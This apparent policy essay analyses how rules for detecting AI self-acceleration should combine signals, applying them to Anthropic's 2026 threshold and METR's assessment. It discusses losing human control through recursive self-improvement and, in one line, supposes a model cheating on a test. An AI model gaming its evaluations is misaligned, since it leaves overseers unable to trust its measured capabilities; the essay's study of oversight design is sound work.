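Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that during the 14-day bar, staff can still use a model cleared for internal use on security, alignment and safety work. Older models can also continue to help with capability research.

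Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Mathur gives the usual gap between American and Chinese models as six to 12 months, of which six weeks is 12% to 23% (author's arithmetic). A company that delays alone therefore gives up a much larger share of its lead than a country whose companies all delay together.

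The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it. Amodei wrote that holding back launches had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

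The cost of a missed warning also depends on the response. It is the harm the response would have prevented, minus what the response would have cost. If the response would have prevented nothing, missing the warning does no harm, however dangerous the acceleration. The table gives the costs of both errors in weeks of lost progress and assumes a 5% chance of acceleration (all figures illustrative; author's arithmetic).

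| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed warning | Ratio | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of records | 0.1 weeks | 6 weeks | 60 | Any-of |
| Six-week delay | 6 weeks | 30 weeks | 5 | 2-of-3 |
| One-year halt | 52 weeks | 40 weeks | 0.8 | All-of |

The differences between the rows are a reason to give each stage its own rule instead of using one trigger for everything. If a missed warning always loses 30 weeks, any-of is best only for responses that lose less than about four and a half days, and all-of only for those that lose more than about 22 weeks. Amodei's three measures all fall between those limits, where 2-of-3 is best, even if each day of waiting loses a full day of progress. If the chance of acceleration is 1%, all-of becomes best for the six-week delay and the legal waiting period, while 2-of-3 remains best for the 14-day bar (illustrative; author's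 arithmetic).

An expensive response can also gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how long each measure would delay the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does.

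| Measure | Delay to automated AI research (median) | Delay to automated white-collar work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the acceleration | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low, and he describes the estimates for the longer waiting period as highly uncertain. Those estimates are also based on applying the waiting period to every small improvement in an AI model from January 2027, which is more than Amodei proposed. Still, the comparison shows why a response shouldn't be judged by how much it hurts, since a six-week delay can make a product six weeks late and barely slow an acceleration.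 Anthropic also wanted the delay to allow time for security and alignment work.

None of Amodei's measures depends on evidence of acceleration. Anthropic delayed pretraining although no incident had occurred, and the waiting periods apply to each sufficiently advanced new model. In the expected-loss calculation, responding every time is better than the any-of rule only if the loss from a miss is at least 1,730 times the loss from a false alarm. If a 14-day wait loses two weeks of progress, a miss would have to be as bad as losing about 67 years of progress (illustrative; author's arithmetic). This comparison overstates the objection to responding every time, because staff can use the wait to test a new model, which is worthwhile even in an ordinary period. A standing rule can also be simpler to enforce, since nobody has to prove that research is accelerating.

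### If a missed acceleration cannot be undone

In a factory or hospital, people can usually learn from a missed warning. Those who fear AI self-acceleration doubt that people could do the same after missing a warning of it. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic warned in June that recursive self-improvement without adequate safeguards could make it significantly harder for people to keep meaningful control over AI development.

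The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) applies this argument to the 14-day bar in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six generations of models remain between the takeoff of self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days delay that point by a total of 84 days. He calls the assumption of six generations optimistic and concludes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

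Irreversibility makes a miss worse, possibly by a very large factor. If one in 100 missed accelerations led to a loss 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, those losses alone would make the average miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (illustrative figures; author's arithmetic). Irreversibility also removes the benefit of repeated reviews, since catching an acceleration at the third review helps little if people lost control after the first.

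But someone who accepts the argument in its strongest form shouldn't want an any-of trigger, because above a ratio of about 1,730 the better choice in this calculation is to respond before any signal fires. Häggström's advice to stop now is consistent with that, and so is Lifland's preference for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating an international slowdown with China. Triggers suit people who think the danger is serious but would accept some chance of missing it.

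Amodei holds an intermediate view. In September he expected that powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right about the time needed, one six-week response would provide only 6% to 12% of it, and one 90-day response 12% to 25% (author's arithmetic). The value of a correct warning would then depend on the whole series of responses that follows it.

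### If false alarms hand the lead to rivals

Stopping also has dangers if others continue. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Fortune reports that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that pausing work on its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

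The aggregation rule determines how quickly false alarms would use up a country's lead. With four independent reviews a year and a six-week halt after each alarm, false alarms would stop development for an average of 6.5 weeks a year under any-of, about five days under 2-of-3 and a few hours under all-of. Under any-of, a country six months ahead would lose its whole lead in about four years, assuming that rivals never stopped (illustrative; author's arithmetic). This is a strong objection to pairing any-of with a halt, but it has little force against 2-of-3 and almost none against responding with inspections instead.

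People also disagree about how much of the lead a country needs. thezvi thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to manage the risk, so he considers this objection to a pause fairly weak. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and therefore requires international agreement. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that even a small loss of position is decisive will consider a false alarm very harmful and will accept only an all-of rule or no trigger at all.

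Another objection is that a rule can protect established companies from domestic competition. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were sincere, but a rule can have this effect even if nobody intended it to.

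How a false alarm affects competition between large and small developers depends on the response it triggers. A temporary halt that applies only to the most advanced developers gives smaller companies time to catch up. Audits, secure facilities and resident evaluators cost nearly as much for a small developer as for a large one, so false alarms that trigger them burden newcomers more. The designer can limit this burden by having the public pay for inspections that find nothing, or by exempting developers too small to cause the target condition.

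Companies also have a reason to overstate the cost of a false alarm, and outsiders can't easily check their figures. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delayed work can begin. It also notes that the company had already disclosed to investors in October a delay of more than a month as a competitive risk.

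Even an honest company will choose a rule that requires more signals than the public would want, because the company bears most of the harm from a false alarm and other people bear most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does society 60 times as much harm as a false alarm, but only a tenth of the harm from a miss falls on the company. For the company, a miss is only 6 times as harmful as a false alarm, so it will prefer 2-of-3 where society would prefer any-of (illustrative; author's arithmetic). This is a reason to let a public body decide how harmful each error is, after hearing the companies' evidence.

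### Automatic firing or informed judgement

Once the rule is in place, someone must decide whether the trigger is automatic or advisory. An automatic trigger starts the response whenever the count or index reaches its threshold, while an advisory trigger only informs people, who then decide whether to respond.

The best-known evidence for automatic rules comes from psychology. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared two ways of predicting the same kind of outcome. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in mechanical prediction, a formula or table always turns the same information into the same answer. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and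 substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The type of expert and their experience made little difference.

These results may not carry over to AI self-acceleration. Researchers could typically build such formulas from many past cases with known outcomes, such as patients who had or hadn't recovered, and check the experts against the same outcomes. Nobody has a set of past accelerations to use for estimating weights or testing whether a committee does worse than a count. Conditions also change faster than in most of those studies, because each new generation of models can alter what a signal means.

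In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models*, Dawes (1979) found that formulas with equal or otherwise unfitted weights often predicted better than experts, provided that someone had chosen sensible variables and knew which direction counted as worse. A 2-of-3 rule is a formula of this type, so a lack of data for fitting weights doesn't rule it out. But Dawes had outcome data to show that the formulas worked. Some evidence also favours judgement. In the survey about notifying the WHO of fictitious events, the national offices' judgement cleared more of the harmless events than a strict count of their answers would have.

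Automatic rules are also harder to argue with, an advantage that doesn't depend on their accuracy. A decision to halt training would come when the company had the most to lose and its lawyers were best prepared. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases through a well-defined administrative process designed to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment.

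The waiting period Amodei proposes combines the two approaches. Its minimum length is fixed, and an agency can extend it at its discretion. Even the fixed part requires judgement, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". It is better to decide what counts as significant before the question arises for a particular model.

A designer can calculate when judgement improves a trigger. Suppose a panel can cancel alarms from a 2-of-3 trigger, and it cancels 80% of false alarms and 10% of true ones. At a 5% chance of acceleration, the panel reduces the expected loss only if the loss from a miss is less than about five times the loss from a false alarm. If the loss from a miss is 50 times as large, the panel helps only if it cancels fewer than one in 100 true alarms (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

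Suppose the panel may instead start the response when only one signal has fired, and that it does so in half of the accelerations and a tenth of the ordinary reviews where this happens. Giving the panel this power is worthwhile if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

Judgement is therefore most useful for cancelling very disruptive responses and starting less disruptive ones. A panel might reasonably cancel a year-long halt or order an inspection on weak evidence, but letting it cancel inspections would mostly lead to more missed warnings. The rule could start a halt automatically after, say, ten days unless an independent panel cancels it and publishes its reasons within that time.

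Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began comparing experts with formulas in the 1950s, described when an expert should overrule a formula. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. An AI panel might similarly learn that a company misclassified its computing power or that a model cheated on a test. To cancel an alarm, the panel should have to name the fact that makes the reading wrong, not just feel that the alarm is exaggerated. It should also record every alarm, every cancellation and what later proved true, because these records would be the first data for testing the rule against the panel.

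## Applying the rules to Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026

Anthropic has a written threshold for acceleration, and during 2026 both the company and METR judged whether it had been reached, so the rules can be tried on real readings. One reading is almost exactly at the threshold, and another is missing from the public record.

### The threshold in force

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

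- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to the research (*P*).
- The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models (*F*).
- It is plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity, is a substantial cause of the doubling (*C*).
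- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely (*L*).

With *S* for full substitution, the threshold has the form

$$S \ \text{or}\ (P \ \text{and}\ F \ \text{and}\ C \ \text{and}\ L)$$

Nobody claims that *S* holds. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting staff, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The outcome therefore depends on the all-of rule in the second half.

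The four conditions need different amounts of proof. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. People often shorten the threshold to "AI doubles the pace of progress", which is stricter because it requires AI to account for the whole doubling.

The rule was looser in the spring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from 2 April, had no condition *F*, and *L* required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. METR sees a significant risk that further progress could lead to even faster acceleration, which easily meets the April wording. It is debatable whether this finding also shows that greater acceleration is "likely".

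Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. At this level, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work, systematically test its models' alignment, strengthen internal attempts to break its safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, including protection against malicious insiders, but says it can't commit to those measures on its own. A false alarm that leads to better logs and outside review is far less harmful than one that stops training, so requiring all four conditions is a strict rule for this response. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding measures attached, may be sensible.

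### Faster progress and more productive researchers

The doubling refers to how fast capabilities improve. A footnote in version 3.1, which version 3.4 keeps, defines a doubled rate as one year's progress matching two years at the baseline rate, and distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

In the footnote's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

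Suppose AI makes researchers productive enough to double the pace of algorithmic progress, while computing power grows as before. In a year, algorithms then improve ninefold and computing power grows threefold, for a combined gain of 27-fold. At the baseline rate of ninefold a year, that gain would take a year and a half (27 = 9^1.5). Doubling the overall pace without faster growth in computing power would require algorithmic progress to run at three times its baseline pace (author's arithmetic).

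If the trigger uses staff estimates, the result depends on whether it measures productivity or the pace of capability progress. Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, which according to The Indian Express was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A trigger set at doubled productivity would therefore have fired on the earlier estimate of around 6-fold, well before METR finished its work. The measured pace of capability progress was still slightly below 2x.

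### What METR found

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on running AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR published the assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

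The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. This range is wider than the 95% interval because it also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

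Much of the evidence for the faster pace comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express identifies three that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. An outside body that relied on released models would have had much weaker grounds for firing a trigger.

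METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't account for why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It called this estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

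The 12-fold productivity figure had little influence on these conclusions. According to Infobae, it came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the assessment, lists reasons the estimate of acceleration could be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

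METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

### The verdicts during 2026

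In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated it fully. In summarizing its staff survey, Anthropic also counted one missing response as a "no", a small example of treating missing data as a negative result.

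METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any key field.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report on whether AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

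By one of Anthropic's leading indicators, the speedup came to 1.97, according to METR's own calculation from numbers in the private version. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

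The estimates in Anthropic's system cards then rose from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

"Plausible" is weaker than the policy requires, because version 3.4 accepts plausibility only for the cause of a doubling, not for the doubling itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' report. After reading it and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

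McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a further report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

Anthropic could declare the threshold met based on models it has not finished, because the definition lets it "expect" the pace to double instead of observing that it has. This makes the rule more useful as a warning. But the definition gives no time limit, so someone who expects the doubling next quarter and someone who expects it in five years could both call the condition satisfied. A designer who copies the wording should add a time limit, such as six months.

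### Testing the "and"

The index estimate narrowly misses the pace condition, while METR's estimate of AI's share easily meets the condition on cause. The two figures can also be combined to estimate how much of the pace is due to AI. A pace of 1.9 exceeds the old rate by 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that excess, it contributed 0.72, and the AI-caused pace is about 1.7 (author's arithmetic). Anthropic would still be clearly below the strict short version of the threshold.

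On a still stricter reading of the policy, condition *P* compares the current pace with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. If causes other than AI account for the remaining 0.18, progress without AI would now run at 1.18 times the old rate, and the actual pace is only about 1.6 times that rate (author's arithmetic).

The table gives the pace needed under each reading if AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%. The last column treats METR's interval as a probability distribution for the true pace, with a median of 1.9 and the same upper end (author's arithmetic).

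| Reading | Pace needed, relative to the old rate | Chance that the true pace is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled and AI is a substantial cause | 2.0 | about 0.4 |
| AI's contribution alone doubles the old rate | 2.25 | about 0.2 |
| The pace is double what it would now be without AI | 2.67 | about 0.04 |

A committee could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met, because the chance varies tenfold depending on how the threshold is read. If AI had caused all of the acceleration, all three readings would give 2. They differ only because METR attributes 20% of the acceleration to other causes, and its estimate of that share is very uncertain.

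The old rate may also be a poor baseline. If AI was already making research 10% faster before October 2025, the true rate without AI was lower, and the ratio rises from 1.9 to about 2.1 (illustrative; author's arithmetic). But METR also considers it possible that earlier growth was unusually slow, in which case the ratio would exaggerate the speedup. Condition *F* guards against a slow baseline by also requiring a comparison with the fastest earlier period. The published ratio of 1.9 isn't enough to make that comparison.

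### Running the rules on three signals

Suppose a designer had set three thresholds before METR's assessment: a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success, a capability index rising at twice its earlier rate, and an agent compute share of 25%.

The first signal has probably reached its threshold. METR judged that the leading companies' internal models likely had time horizons of 16 hours or more in early 2026, and Anthropic has since trained three models that are more capable. The second signal is at 1.9, just below its threshold. The third signal's value is not public, although METR saw the spending it is based on.

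The table also includes an equally weighted index, which uses the scales from the earlier section and a threshold of 0.5. On those scales, 16 hours scores 0.67 and a pace of 1.9 scores 0.45 (author's arithmetic).

| Rule | Pace counted as 1.9 | Pace rounded to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | Fires | Fires |
| 2-of-3 | Fires only if compute share is at least 25% | Fires |
| All-of | Does not fire | Fires only if compute share is at least 25% |
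| Equal-weight index | Fires if compute share is at least about 19% | Fires if compute share is at least about 17% |

Only the any-of rule gives the same answer in every case, and that answer depends on the time horizon alone. The rule would have fired in early 2026, before Anthropic's own estimates came near a doubling. That would have been a useful reason to inspect the company's records but a weak reason to halt training, because a long time horizon doesn't establish that research has become faster.

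Public information doesn't settle whether the 2-of-3 trigger fires unless someone rounds the pace up from 1.9 or applies a rule for missing readings. At 1.9, the trigger fires if the missing compute share is counted as fired, and otherwise doesn't. Anthropic has the compute share figure that would decide the outcome.

The all-of rule doesn't fire, because the pace is below 2. With the pace rounded up, it becomes undecidable instead.

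Rounding the pace from 1.9 to 2 affects the index least, lowering the compute share it needs by less than three percentage points. The time horizon matters much more, because "at least 16 hours" sets no upper limit. If the true figure were 64 hours, a compute share of only 2.5% would fire the index at a pace of 1.9 (author's arithmetic). Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure, so this uncertainty won't disappear soon. If the designer had set the first threshold at 40 hours, a reading of "at least 16" wouldn't settle that signal either, and at a pace of 1.9 even the any-of rule would be undecided.

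In September, Anthropic published a different measure that could fill the gap. It said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If this figure replaced agent compute share and the threshold stayed at 25%, the signal would exceed the threshold by one percentage point and the 2-of-3 rule would fire.

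But the two figures measure different things, because agents can lead projects that use little computing power and can work by the thousands on projects led by people. Choosing a substitute after seeing its value also lets the designer pick the outcome, which a rule set in advance should prevent.

The 26% doesn't measure speed either. If it represented 26% of research time and AI reduced that time to nothing, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (author's arithmetic). The change in the figure over time is more informative. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A trend based on so few months could easily change before then.

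### How much depends on rounding

Rounding estimates before comparing them with the threshold of 2 effectively lowers the threshold. Rounding to the nearest whole number lowers it to 1.5, so the Opus 5.5 estimate of at least 1.5 would have triggered the signal in September. Rounding to one decimal place lowers it to 1.95, so METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's indicator in the August report would have triggered the signal, but its later index estimate of 1.9 would not.

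The same assessment can support both answers. NDTV quotes METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That fits the policy's footnote, which defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. But the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.9, just short of a doubling. Any rule that treats these as different verdicts relies on more precision than the measurement has.

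A designer can avoid rounding by stating how the signal should treat the interval. The three obvious choices produce very different effective thresholds. The table assumes that later estimates have the same proportional uncertainty as METR's (author's arithmetic).

| The signal fires when | Lowest estimate that fires | Result for METR's 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches 2 | about 1.4 | Fires |
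| The central estimate reaches 2 | 2.0 | Does not fire |
| The lower end of the interval reaches 2 | about 2.5 | Does not fire |

The first choice, which resembles Anthropic's 2025 policy on missing evidence, suits a response such as outside review. The third choice would suit a long halt, where a false alarm does more harm. But the third choice would also give a company a reason to supply poor data, since a wider interval means the estimate must be higher to set off the trigger. Under the first choice, better data helps the company only if its true pace is below 2.

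### The case for overall judgement

Anthropic and METR each weighed the evidence as a whole rather than using a counting rule. Anthropic designed its policy for this approach. The company writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for analysis and argument instead.

METR used judgement and gave the 12-fold staff estimate very little weight, whereas a rule with a staff-survey signal would have counted it as one full vote. METR also used evidence that no list of three signals would include, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and interviews about what was holding research back. Judgement is almost the only way to assess the condition on cause, because no instrument measures how much of an acceleration is due to AI.

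The conclusion also contradicted METR's expectations. According to thezvi, its team had thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and dependence on computing power. Evidence that persuades sceptics deserves some weight, even when others can't see it.

The August report is the first evidence against relying on judgement. Anthropic and METR looked at the same private estimate, slightly below 2. Anthropic told the public "not yet", while METR would have said "roughly two". Both descriptions are accurate, but they would lead a reader to opposite expectations about the threshold. A rule requiring Anthropic to publish the estimate and its interval would have removed the choice of wording.

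Judgement is also hard to check from outside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report already relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In November, most of the best evidence was redacted. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that what drove the speedup was commercially sensitive and that revealing it could help other developers go faster. He may be right about the danger, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

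METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, although they have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is in a more difficult position because it judges for itself whether it has met its threshold. It did so this autumn while preparing to sell shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company and existing shareholders sought up to $64.4 billion from the public offering. The sale gave Anthropic financial reasons to care how people described its pace, though it isn't obvious which answer would have helped the sale. Fast progress attracts investors, but Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that the company also had to warn them in its prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than it could develop safety measures.

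Careful judgement also takes time. METR's finding that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold appeared 113 days later. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay is equivalent to about seven months of earlier progress (author's arithmetic). A 2-of-3 rule with one-decimal rounding could have fired in August, using the 1.97 from Anthropic's private report. But it would have relied on a single indicator that Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, so the trigger might have been wrong.

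The 2-of-3 rule might have been decidable despite the redactions. METR saw how much Anthropic spent on running agents, so it might have been able to give the yes-or-no answer on compute share that a k-of-n rule needs. That answer would count only if someone had set the 25% threshold before METR looked.
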